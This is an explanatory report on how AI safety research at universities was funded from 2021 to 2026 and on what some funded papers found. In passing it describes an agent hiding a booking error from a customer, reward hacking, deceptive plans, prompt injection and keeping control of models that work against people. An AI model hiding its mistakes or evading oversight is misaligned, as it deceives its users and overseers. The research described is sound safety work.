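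AI companies also have a much larger role. DARPA (2026) drew the program's research challenges partly from a January workshop with eight leading companies and chief AI officers from the military. NSF and DARPA settled on 15 challenges, which they plan to revisit every six months. Companies, universities and government agencies are to share a forum that funds and manages the research, with access to the companies' models and computing power. That access could remove one of the main obstacles for academics. The arrangement also gives companies a say in which questions academics ask, and companies may not welcome some of the most useful ones.

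DARPA asked universities to describe by 22 June what they could offer and received nearly 130 responses, according to its *AI Forge*. According to GovSignals, teams will pitch their projects in person, a governing council will choose the winners, and the non-profit Riverside Research will handle the contracts. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a consultancy's summary, lists expected funding of about $750,000 to $3 million or more per project.

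Each AI Forge project lasts at most 12 months, compared with three or four years under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. An established group can adapt one of its existing methods in a year, but a professor can't recruit a new PhD student, train them and get results in that time. AI Forge may therefore fund more research on control and robustness than the earlier program did while training fewer people to do it.

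## What new routes to academic funding opened between 2023 and 2025?

From late 2023, several new programs offered academics money for AI safety research. Most dealt with language models, which had been a small part of NSF's program. Open Philanthropy ran two large calls for proposals and funded a regranting program, in which another organisation picks the final recipients. Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation made their own grants, and AI companies contributed to two joint funds.

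| Route | Who paid | Who chose | Size of each grant | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark call, 2023–2024 | Open Philanthropy | Its staff | About $300,000 to $3 million | $25 million in total |
| FAR.AI regranting | Open Philanthropy | FAR.AI, after experts nominated candidates | No amounts listed | Four listed |
| Schmidt Sciences | Schmidt Sciences | Schmidt Sciences | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million (2026 terms) | Titles listed |
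| Cooperative AI Foundation | The foundation | The foundation | $150,974 and $213,707 at two US universities | Five listed by July 2025 |
| AI Safety Fund | AI developers and philanthropies | The fund, after a review | No amounts listed | 11 in the latest group, from over 100 proposals |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropies | A program run by the UK government | No amounts listed | First 60, from over 800 applications |
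| Call for AI safety research, 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Its staff | About $50,000 to $5 million | About $40 million planned |

### Tests for AI agents

Open Philanthropy's late-2023 call for proposals followed surprisingly fast progress in models like GPT-4. Some experts predicted that AI agents would outperform professionals at almost every task within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, that let it work through a task in many steps. Open Philanthropy argued that existing tests could not settle the disagreement. Most posed self-contained questions, and the few for agents relied on games or simple web searches, so rising scores might not change a sceptic's mind.

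Open Philanthropy offered to pay for benchmarks of AI agents doing consequential work. Anyone could apply, and each grant would last six months to two years and include money for computing. Applicants had to build a set of tasks and report how at least one agent performed on them. Ajeya Cotra, who had written the 2021 research direction on human feedback, led the call.

Open Philanthropy wanted the benchmarks that professors proposed to have construct validity, meaning that a high score should show that an agent could do the job being tested. In a benchmark for accounting, for example, real ledgers would be better than number puzzles. The hardest tasks also had to be consequential, which usually meant that a human expert would need at least a few hours for them. Finally, scores should rise gradually as agents improved, because a benchmark gives no early warning if scores jump from 5 per cent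 to 80 per cent between one model and the next. Open Philanthropy suggested partial credit and a range of easy and hard tasks, but admitted that it didn't know how to guarantee a gradual rise.

Open Philanthropy's call was about AI's capabilities, and it wanted to know what agents could do when they didn't refuse harmful requests. It ruled out tests of whether agents would refuse, and benchmarks of a model's alignment, values or fairness. A professor who had spent two years on alignment under the 2021 call could not use this one to continue that work.

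The call closed in July 2024, after Open Philanthropy had awarded $25 million. The table shows eight of the grants to universities. The figures for Karthik Narasimhan and Graham Neubig come from *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, an online post that criticises both awards.

| Lead researchers | University | Amount | Subject of the benchmark | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang | Stanford | $2,937,000 | Cybersecurity | Open Philanthropy |
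| Alex Leader, Dan Zhao and He He | New York University | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations | Open Philanthropy |
| Karthik Narasimhan | Princeton | $1,045,620 | Software engineering | *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* |
| Tatsunori Hashimoto | Stanford | $880,000 | Ideas for machine-learning research | Longterm Wiki |
| Arvind Narayanan | Princeton | $863,143 | AI research and development | Longterm Wiki |
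| Daniel Kang | Illinois | $800,000 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |
| Graham Neubig | Carnegie Mellon | $547,452 | Web-based office tasks | *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* |
| Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo and Lucy Cheke | Cambridge | $517,693 | Data science | Longterm Wiki |

These eight grants total about $9.7 million. If they all count towards the $25 million, universities received at least 39 per cent of it. Three projects on hacking and cybersecurity received 60 per cent of the money in the table, and Liang's grant was twice the largest robustness grant Open Philanthropy had made to a professor around 2021. Liang, Hashimoto and Kang had all won money through the 2021 call, so the new call partly funded existing grantees to work on a new subject. Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* (2025) lists another $265,000 grant, made to Kang himself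 in April 2025, nine months after the call had closed.

The objection in the critical post is that Narasimhan and Neubig were building agents as well as testing them. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, a company developing an open-source agent that writes software. Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy had told applicants that he expected some work on agents, because a fair test needs a capable agent, but that most of the effort should go into measurement. One commenter replied that a funder can check a benchmark more easily than most research, which reduces the risk of paying for work it did not intend to fund. The commenter was still mildly sceptical of the grants, suspecting that many benchmarks turn out to be underwhelming.

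The objection to the professors' other work seems weaker, since people who build agents are often the best able to test them. The benchmark itself is more worrying, because any developer, including one with no interest in safety, can use a realistic public test of software engineering to see what to improve. Open Philanthropy had considered this risk before opening the call and decided that the benefits outweighed it.

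The call dominated Open Philanthropy's technical grants while it lasted. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outside tally from October 2024, counted $28 million in such grants so far that year, 68 per cent of it for evaluations and benchmarks. By the same count, funding for everything else had fallen by about 80 per cent since 2022. Jake Mendel's *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) gives a full-year total of $40 million. Even so, a professor who wanted to work on interpretability or human feedback had a much better chance of getting a grant in 2022 than in 2024.

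Open Philanthropy also ran a companion call for research on the effects of language models, such as surveys and forecasts. According to Coefficient Giving, it closed in May 2024 after only $2 million in grants, including one for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic impact. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a successor to the benchmark call. The new call covered benchmarks relevant to global catastrophes, better evaluation methods, and ways to give outsiders access to companies' models.

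### Nomination instead of application

FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to pass on to academics and independent researchers. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more. A specialist who nominates a colleague probably knows her work better than a foundation's staff do. But a professor whom no nominator knows cannot be considered, so regranting still relies on the personal networks that Open Philanthropy had hoped to get beyond with its 2021 call.

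FAR.AI lists four grants, all to researchers at universities. Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley is trying to explain the decisions of systems that outplay people at chess and Go. He plans to use weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one. Board games suit this work because a program's moves can be better than any human's but still easy to score. Florian Tramèr's project at ETH Zurich covers several kinds of failure, including those caused by corrupted training data and by hostile instructions hidden in material a model reads.

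The other two recipients, Wenbo Guo at Santa Barbara and Ashwinee Panda at Maryland, also work on defending language models against attacks. Three of the four grants went to the kind of security research NSF had refused to fund. FAR.AI has said it plans to open public calls on particular topics, which would let academics apply directly.

### Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation

By 2025 academics could apply to more sources of funding. Open Philanthropy referred applicants to Schmidt Sciences, several UK government schemes, a benchmark competition from the Center for AI Safety, and the Foresight Institute, which also makes AI grants.

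The Schmidt Sciences program appears to have been worth $10 million, based on an announcement linked in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many of the projects in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* concern agents. One, "Formalizing Prompt Injection Defenses", seeks to protect agents from instructions planted in a web page or email. Another aims to measure and reduce the harm agents do when they interact with people, tools or each other. Other projects study models that use extra computing time to reason before they answer. One tests whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

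These topics are closer to mainstream machine learning than Open Philanthropy's worries about power-seeking AI are, but the two overlap. For example, if a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, people can't use that reasoning to check a medical diagnosis or catch a deceptive plan.

Schmidt Sciences made larger grants available in 2026. According to *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research* (Griffin, 2026), researchers could request up to $1 million for a focused study, or from $1 million to more than $5 million for a multi-year collaboration. They could also request computing power, either as money or as access to the funder's own machines. The deadline was 17 May 2026. A multi-year grant of this size could support several PhD students to the end of their degrees, unlike the two-year grants from the 2021 call.

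The Cooperative AI Foundation makes much smaller grants, for research on how AI agents can cooperate with each other and with people. It gave Eugene Vinitsky at New York University $150,974 to study how an agent can learn to work with unfamiliar partners after only a few encounters. He planned to create a varied set of strategies and make the agent favour those with short descriptions, since a simple convention is easier for a newcomer to pick up. The test is a version of the strategy game Diplomacy, in which a good agent should form stable alliances that benefit everyone without letting other players exploit it.

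At Harvard, Finale Doshi-Velez received $213,707 for a project on negotiations in humanitarian crises. An aid organisation trying to get food through a war zone may have to broker an agreement among several hostile groups over many rounds. Her project uses reinforcement-learning agents to suggest which coalitions to build, and language models to extract the important facts from old case files. She planned to test the tool first on ordinary people in invented situations and then on teams of real negotiators. The grant runs from 2024 to 2027 and averages about $70,000 a year, less per year than any robustness professor received from a three-year grant around 2021.

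The Cooperative AI Foundation also funds researchers outside machine learning. It lists Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, as its first early-career grantee. She is developing ways to measure whether AI systems could coerce people. Some of the abilities that enable coercion, such as making a commitment believable, also help people cooperate, so it is difficult to treat them as simply dangerous. In July 2025, the foundation planned to announce four more grants that year and expected to open new applications soon.

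### Money from AI companies

AI companies also began to pay for outside safety research, usually alongside philanthropies. In late 2023, leading developers and several philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund with over $10 million. In *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, reports 11 new grants totaling over $5 million, chosen from more than 100 proposals. One went to the University of Illinois to evaluate the cybersecurity risks of agents that can use computers, and another went to the University of Toronto to study how sanctions regulate groups of AI agents. Some of the other grants went to private companies and non-profits.

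The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and others joined later, and the total rose to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute has announced the first 60 awards from more than 800 applications, an acceptance rate of about 7 per cent. The AI Safety Fund accepted at most 11 per cent. Grants from both were easier to win than an Open Phil AI Fellowship had been.

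Joint funds reduce the conflict of interest of company money because no single company pays for the whole grant, and a government program reduces it further. Companies also contribute knowledge of how the strongest models work, which most philanthropies can't offer. But they are likely to withdraw more quickly than a foundation if research becomes inconvenient or profits fall.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted in 2025

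In early 2025 Open Philanthropy returned to alignment with a call for technical safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, more than twice what the 2021 call eventually paid, and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) describes 21 research areas in five groups, with stars marking the areas staff were especially eager to fund and daggers marking those where a proposal would have to be unusually good. Staff advised applicants considering several areas to avoid those marked with a dagger and, ideally, choose one marked with a star.

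| Group | Areas | Stars | Daggers | One example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Making a model forget dangerous knowledge |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Finding out whether models have stable preferences |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Monitoring a model's internal activity with probes |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Explaining why models generalise well or badly |
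| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Thinking more clearly about risks from powerful AI |

Half of the eight starred research areas are in adversarial machine learning. Open Philanthropy's idea of that field had changed since the robustness grants, from altering the pixels of a photograph to testing language models. One team builds a language-model system meant to follow its safety rules very reliably, and another looks for cases where it breaks them. Several areas in the first two groups concern whether people could keep control of a model working against them, and whether their methods of overseeing it would still work.

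In the starred area under "trust from first principles", Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to estimate the chance of rare failures from a model's internal structure, without waiting for one to happen. If a model misbehaves once in a million uses, a team that runs 100,000 tests has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a company whose customers use the model ten million times a day would see about ten failures daily.

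The daggers marked a high bar for conceptual work on AI risk, new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and new model designs that are easier to interpret. This is slightly odd, because Open Philanthropy doubted that any existing technique would work on systems far more capable than humans, and said that fundamental research was needed. The high bar may still be sensible if most proposals for a grand new theory are bad and staff struggle to identify the good ones. Open Philanthropy admitted that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew and did not rank research by importance. Even so, a professor who wanted the easiest route to a grant would have proposed an experiment on an existing language model.

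### Rules for choosing a project

A separate guide from Open Philanthropy (2025) sets out eligibility rules, relevant papers and example projects for each area. In the first area, projects had to study "competent" violations of a developer's rules. An agent commits one if it notices that it booked a flight for the wrong day and hides this from the customer, because it is pursuing a goal its developer tried to forbid. A more capable agent might be better at hiding it. Booking the wrong day after misreading the date is just an ordinary mistake, which Open Philanthropy expected to become rarer as models improved. The rule resembles NSF's exclusion of projects that would improve safety mainly by improving performance, but it gives researchers a clearer idea of what to look for.

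Staff also cared more about misbehaviour that nobody is trying to cause than about deliberate attacks, at least in that area, though unlike NSF they didn't rule out attacks. One paper the guide builds on, about agents that carry out harmful requests, is by Maksym Andriushchenko, the robustness specialist who had been an Open Philanthropy fellow in 2022.

The guide recommends demanding tests for some research areas. In research on making models forget, for example, one team erases a set of facts, then gives a second team full access to the model and some of the erased facts. If the second team can use those facts to recover the rest, the knowledge was only hidden. Existing methods had failed such tests badly. Knowing about the test helps newcomers, who might otherwise spend a year on a method that specialists already know is inadequate.

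Open Philanthropy encouraged newcomers to apply even if they had "barely thought about" the topics, and said it had seen many researchers switch into safety and do impactful work. It suggested they read its motivations first and then look for an area that suited their skills. But the guide refers to so many recent papers that a specialist in language models would still have had a large advantage over someone from, say, control theory. Projects also had to study language models or produce insights that could plausibly transfer to them.

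### Three hundred words

Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest and could submit as many ideas as they liked. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks and invite the best applicants to send a full proposal. For a small grant, that proposal and a short video call would probably be enough. A professor with an uncertain idea could fill out the first form in an hour or two, whereas NSF had asked for 15 pages, which took several weeks to write, before it would consider a project.

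The form suited Open Philanthropy too, since it described the call as partly an experiment to find out how many people wanted funding for safety research. A low barrier brings in more applicants, including some who will never accept a grant, but it also gives the funder many short, vague ideas to read.

Academics and graduate students could ask Open Philanthropy for research expenses alone, such as computing or paid access to companies' models. Academics could also request salaries and expenses for a single project, usually lasting six months to two years. Open Philanthropy capped overhead at 10 per cent of direct costs, but would consider paying through a university's gift office if the university charged nothing extra on donations.

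The most unusual offer was Open Philanthropy's start-up packages for new academic laboratories. A new professor needs students, equipment and computing before she has results that could win an ordinary grant, and what she can afford in her first year or two often determines what her laboratory becomes known for. Her university normally provides this money. With a package from Open Philanthropy, she could hire her first students to work on AI safety instead of starting with a less risky subject and hoping to switch later. People still looking for a faculty job could apply, so a candidate might learn that she had funding before choosing between a university and a company.

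### What happened to the applications?

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published how many people applied to the 2025 call, how many grants it made, or what share went to universities. Changes to the timetable suggest that staff had more work than they could handle quickly. The call closed on 15 April 2025, but the form stayed open until 15 July for people whom staff had asked to revise their first submission. To spread out the work, Open Philanthropy then dropped a July deadline for full proposals and considered more of them in August and September. Staff had originally hoped to decide within about two months of an application, but later counted the two months from when they received the full proposal.

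Individual universities have announced some of the awards. Huan Sun at Ohio State won two grants, the university's first from this call, according to its data-analytics institute (TDAI, 2025). One project studies computer-using agents that act against their users' intentions even when the input is harmless, which is very close to the unprompted misbehaviour the guide describes. The other studies the limits of the transformer, the design behind most language models. These include the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "Ada Brown wrote *The Glass Door*" can't identify the author when given only the book's title. The project aims to develop better safeguards, although many researchers with no interest in safety also want to solve this problem.

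Sun had received support from Schmidt Sciences earlier in 2025, and Kang has received money from several Open Philanthropy programs. Their examples show that a professor can build much of a research program on safety funding, but having several grants makes it harder to credit any one of them with the results.

The best available account of the funder's side is by Mendel, who joined Open Philanthropy's technical safety team about a year before writing about the job in late 2025. The team's grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, while its headcount tripled. These totals include support for non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, so they don't measure how much the call itself paid out. Mendel thought the average value of each dollar had stayed about the same. Nobody outside the team has enough information to check this, and he was writing to recruit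 new colleagues.

Mendel had learned that good proposals often don't arrive unprompted, so he spent most of his time writing calls for proposals, suggesting research topics to promising people, and encouraging applicants to be more ambitious. For example, Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt something larger in software verification, and they founded a company, Theorem. They told Mendel they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant. This is better evidence than most funders offer that a grant changed what its recipients did, but it concerns a start-up, not a university laboratory.

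In a comment on the post, a colleague credited Mendel with grants for dozens of projects and thought that many of the researchers would otherwise have stayed out of the field. The colleague gave no names or numbers and was also encouraging people to apply for the job. If the colleague is right, the 2025 call did much of what Dewey had wanted when he began recruiting academics. The colleague also wrote that Open Philanthropy would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory without Mendel, because he knew those areas best. A professor's chances therefore depended partly on whether anyone on a very small staff understood her field.

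A commenter on the same post thought most of the grantmakers lacked a good technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment. The commenter proposed more regranting, so that experienced researchers could direct money without giving up their research. FAR.AI's program already works somewhat like this, but it had also run short of people to evaluate proposals.

### Larger grants and scarce staff time in 2026

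By late 2025 the team had only three people investigating grants. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, another recruitment post, Coefficient Giving estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in grants in the first year. Reaching $30 million through grants of $500,000, a fairly generous amount for a professor, would take 60 grants a year, more than one a week. Two or three large grants to organisations can reach the same total, and each may not take much longer to investigate than a grant to a professor.

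The budget has since grown greatly. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. These figures cover more kinds of work than Mendel's. At its planned size, the 2025 call would be about 4 per cent of the expected 2026 total.

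Much of the new money is going to organisations. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Faster decisions should help professors too, especially those who need to make an offer to a student before another university does.

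Coefficient Giving still funds academics. In its most prominent academic grant of 2026, it approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after their first conversation. The grant is nearly twice the total of the twelve robustness grants. Unlike the earlier grants, it leaves Tsimerman to do much of the recruiting that Open Philanthropy's staff had tried to do one professor at a time.

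## What research came out of the grants, and did recipients change direction?

Open Philanthropy named the professors it funded through the 2021 call but never published their proposals, so the best evidence of which research it funded is in the acknowledgements of their papers. Two papers, one on where language models store facts and one on whether debate helps people judge hard questions, list Open Philanthropy as a financial supporter. For other recipients, the evidence linking the grant to their research is its timing and subject. Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022, and most of the professors whose work can be compared before and after that date had already started on their subjects.

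### Finding a fact inside a language model

David Bau of Northeastern University and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion both received funding for interpretability research. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022), which both co-wrote, examines where a language model stores a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. The paper acknowledges an "AI Alignment grant" from Open Philanthropy that supported Meng, Bau and Belinkov.

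Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers record its internal activity. In the second, they add random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one piece of internal activity to its value from the first run. If the model answers "Seattle" again, that piece was carrying the fact.

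The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring one state in the 15th layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came through the feed-forward modules, which process each word's representation separately. They accounted for up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, which moves information between words.

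The team then tried to rewrite a fact. They treated part of a feed-forward module, a matrix of weights *W*, as a lookup table that turns a key (the subject) into a value (what the model knows about it). Their editing method, ROME, finds the key *k* that the model computes for "Space Needle" and a value *v* that would make it answer "Paris". It then replaces *W* with

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*).

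Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*, so the module now returns Paris. The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which keys are common, and its inverse reduces the change's effect on those keys to protect the module's other memories.

A good edit should still work when the prompt is reworded, and it should not change similar facts. If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, it should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. The team tested this on 7,500 false statements. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL rated the false answer more likely than the true one, how often this held when the prompt was reworded, and how often the model kept the right answer for neighbouring subjects.

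| Method | False answer preferred | Same, reworded | Neighbours still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary further training | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Further training with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a second network trained to make edits | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The other methods either changed the model's answers about unrelated subjects or taught it little more than a single sentence. When the team edited GPT-2 XL to give medicine as the physicist Pierre Curie's field, two of those methods also changed the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, to medicine. ROME left Millikan's field unchanged. But ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in a new city may not name it when asked for that city's landmark.

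An edit can succeed even if the fact is stored somewhere other than where the researchers made the change. Meng and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that edits worked best in roughly the place that causal tracing had picked out. The match is loose, though. The strongest trace was at layer 15, while edits generalised best at layer 18, and the team conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact.

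Other researchers have done more to extend the method than to settle this question. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to a language model that isn't a transformer. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) examines how such edits can damage a model's internal representations, and lists three later editing methods that rest on similar assumptions. It also repeats the causal tracing on a two-layer toy model and finds higher scores in the first layer. This fits the original result, although a model with only two layers is a weak test of it.

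This research is close to what Olah had requested, since the team tested its explanation by changing the network. Its weakness as safety research is that it is about facts concerning landmarks and physicists, and nobody knows whether a model stores an objective in a similar way.

### Does debate help a judge find the truth?

Samuel Bowman of New York University won funding for work on human feedback. His group was testing a method that Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues had proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either system decides between them. The method should work if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

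The group's first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer, each with evidence from the passage. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added counter-arguments, and judges were most accurate when they saw no arguments.

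In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read, whereas judges in the earlier experiments had 90 seconds with the passage. Two debaters who had read the story each defended one answer and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question them and decided when to stop. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team and six of the researchers.

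For comparison, the team used "consultancy", in which the judge talked to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The team meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
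| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

The score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who said "50 per cent" at the start and asked for no more rounds would score −1. Judges in consultancies were right about three-quarters of the time but still averaged below −1, because the formula heavily penalises confident mistakes and deducts points for extra rounds. Only debates between people averaged above −1.

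Debates between people were also about a third shorter than consultancies with people, and the debaters needed to reveal only 3.5 per cent of the story on average. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time, often by withholding the crucial evidence. In a debate the opponent can quote that evidence, which plausibly explains the difference in accuracy.

The evidence is fairly thin, however. If debate made no difference, a ten-point gap would arise by chance about one time in 25 (*p* = 0.04), and after the team allowed for differences between judges, *p* rose to 0.0487, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but only developed the consultancy comparison in June, by which time some participants had changed. Participants had also practised debating for months before they tried a consultancy.

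Debate didn't help when GPT-4 was the expert. The model repeated quotations, rarely engaged with its opponent's arguments and lied so unconvincingly that judges did better when it was defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that debate becomes more useful as debaters improve, because judges' accuracy was 78 per cent in GPT-4's debates and 84 per cent in people's, while in consultancies it was 80 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent with people. But people and GPT-4 differ in many ways besides skill, and the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered. GPT-4 is also an old model now, so its failure is weak evidence about whether debate would work with current ones.

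The 2023 experiment therefore narrowed the claim rather than overturning the earlier experiments. Debate can help if the judge can't see the source but can ask questions and keep the argument going. Those are reasonable conditions for supervising an AI system that knows far more than its user. It is still unclear whether debate helps with questions that no short quotation can settle, such as whether a long piece of reasoning contains a mistake.

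Open Philanthropy's share of the funding for this work is hard to determine. Eric and Wendy Schmidt also supported Bowman, NSF helped fund the work, and OpenAI provided access to GPT-4. Open Philanthropy had also made a separate, smaller grant for Bowman's research, so its mention in the acknowledgements doesn't prove that money from the 2021 call paid for the debates.

### Looking for what a model believes

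Dan Klein of Berkeley, an established specialist in natural-language processing, received a grant for work on truthful and honest AI. Eight months after the awards, he, Jacob Steinhardt and two other researchers published a method for identifying which statements a language model represents as true.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They gave a model the same question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded its internal activity each time. They then trained a probe to turn each recording into a probability that the statement is true. Nobody told the probe which answers were correct. Writing *p*⁺ for the "yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "no" version, the training made this sum as small as possible:

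(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second part penalises probabilities near 0.5. It is 0.25 for a pair of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.0025 for 0.95 and 0.05.

If the method works, it could detect when a model's output contradicts what it represents internally, even on questions that people can't answer. But other properties besides truth also flip between "yes" and "no". If each prompt mentions what a character called Alice thinks, for example, then whether Alice would agree with the statement also flips, and a probe that had learned her opinion would score perfectly.

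Researchers soon raised this kind of objection. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the method removes the most obvious difference between the paired statements, their wording, and assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. That assumption can be wrong. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) makes similar criticisms and cites another paper titled "Still no lie detector for language models". The original result now looks more like a good question and a clever first attempt than a working tool. It has still been useful because its weaknesses are specific enough for other people to work on.

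Klein's grant may not have paid for this research. Steinhardt also had Open Philanthropy money, so any Open Philanthropy funding for the paper could have come through either of them.

### A professor who kept his subject

Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan received a grant to measure and forecast risks. He specializes in empirical game-theoretic analysis, which uses repeated simulations to study strategic situations too complicated to solve on paper.

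Suppose two firms each choose between a cautious trading program and an aggressive one. Simulations show that both earn 10 if both are cautious and 6 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, it earns 12 and the cautious firm earns 5. Each firm earns more by being aggressive whatever the other does, so both end up with 6 instead of 10. Researchers can then train a new program to beat the current ones, add it to the payoff table and solve the game again.

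Wellman's work looks much the same before and after the award. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of the train-and-add approach, cites a 2006 article of his on the methods of empirical game-theoretic analysis and several of his articles on the same subject from 2023 and 2024. In 2023 he and a colleague published *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models*, which combines game analysis with learned models of how an environment behaves. In 2024 he was the first-named author of *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of the field.

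Predicting how AI agents will compete could matter for safety if companies deploy millions of them, and Wellman was well placed to do it. But Open Philanthropy's call was for measurements of reward hacking and of models that pursue the wrong objective, which are failures of a single system. Either Open Philanthropy took a broader view of risk than it described in its call, or Wellman proposed something narrower that his best-known papers don't reflect. A grant can pay for one student's project without changing the rest of a laboratory's work.

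### Influence, selection or a new label

When research matches the grant that preceded it, the money may have influenced the work, the funder may have selected people who were already going that way, or the researchers may have relabelled what they were doing. The table shows what recipients did before and after the awards, based on the references in their papers and Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its grants.

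| Recipient | Before | After | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau | Rewriting what image-generating networks have learned (2020) | Locating and rewriting facts in language models | Same method, new kind of model |
| Belinkov | What translation models learn about word structure (2017); limits of probes (2021) | Locating facts in language models | Small |
| Bowman | Reading comprehension; one-round debates by April 2022 | Longer debates with an active judge | Small |
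| Klein | Natural-language processing | What models represent as true | Possibly large |
| Wellman | Empirical game-theoretic analysis | The same | Little or none |
| Kang | Robustness to unforeseen attacks | Human feedback, then AI agents that hack | Large |

In most of these cases, the funder selected researchers who were already working in that direction. The paper on locating facts first appeared in February 2022, a month after the call closed and two months before Open Philanthropy made the awards, so the researchers must have done the main work before receiving the grant. In 2020 Bau had edited an image network by inserting a new key and value, and he and his colleagues later adapted this idea to GPT. The grant could still have paid for later versions of the paper or for its sequel, which extended the method to many facts at once.

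Bowman's first debate paper came out in the same month as the awards. Roger Grosse of Toronto, whose grant was for interpretability, had already co-written a 2021 paper about a weak checker that verifies answers from a stronger, untrusted system. David Krueger of Cambridge had co-written a 2018 research agenda for aligning AI agents. Open Philanthropy did not need to persuade these researchers that the subject was worth studying.

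Relabelling is harder to detect because it leaves the research unchanged. Wellman's case is consistent with relabelling. Part of Bau's is too, since DARPA also supported his work on the fact-locating paper, partly under an explainable AI program. This was not dishonest, because one experiment can serve both funders' purposes. But if both funders count the paper as a result of their own program, at least one is probably overstating what its money achieved.

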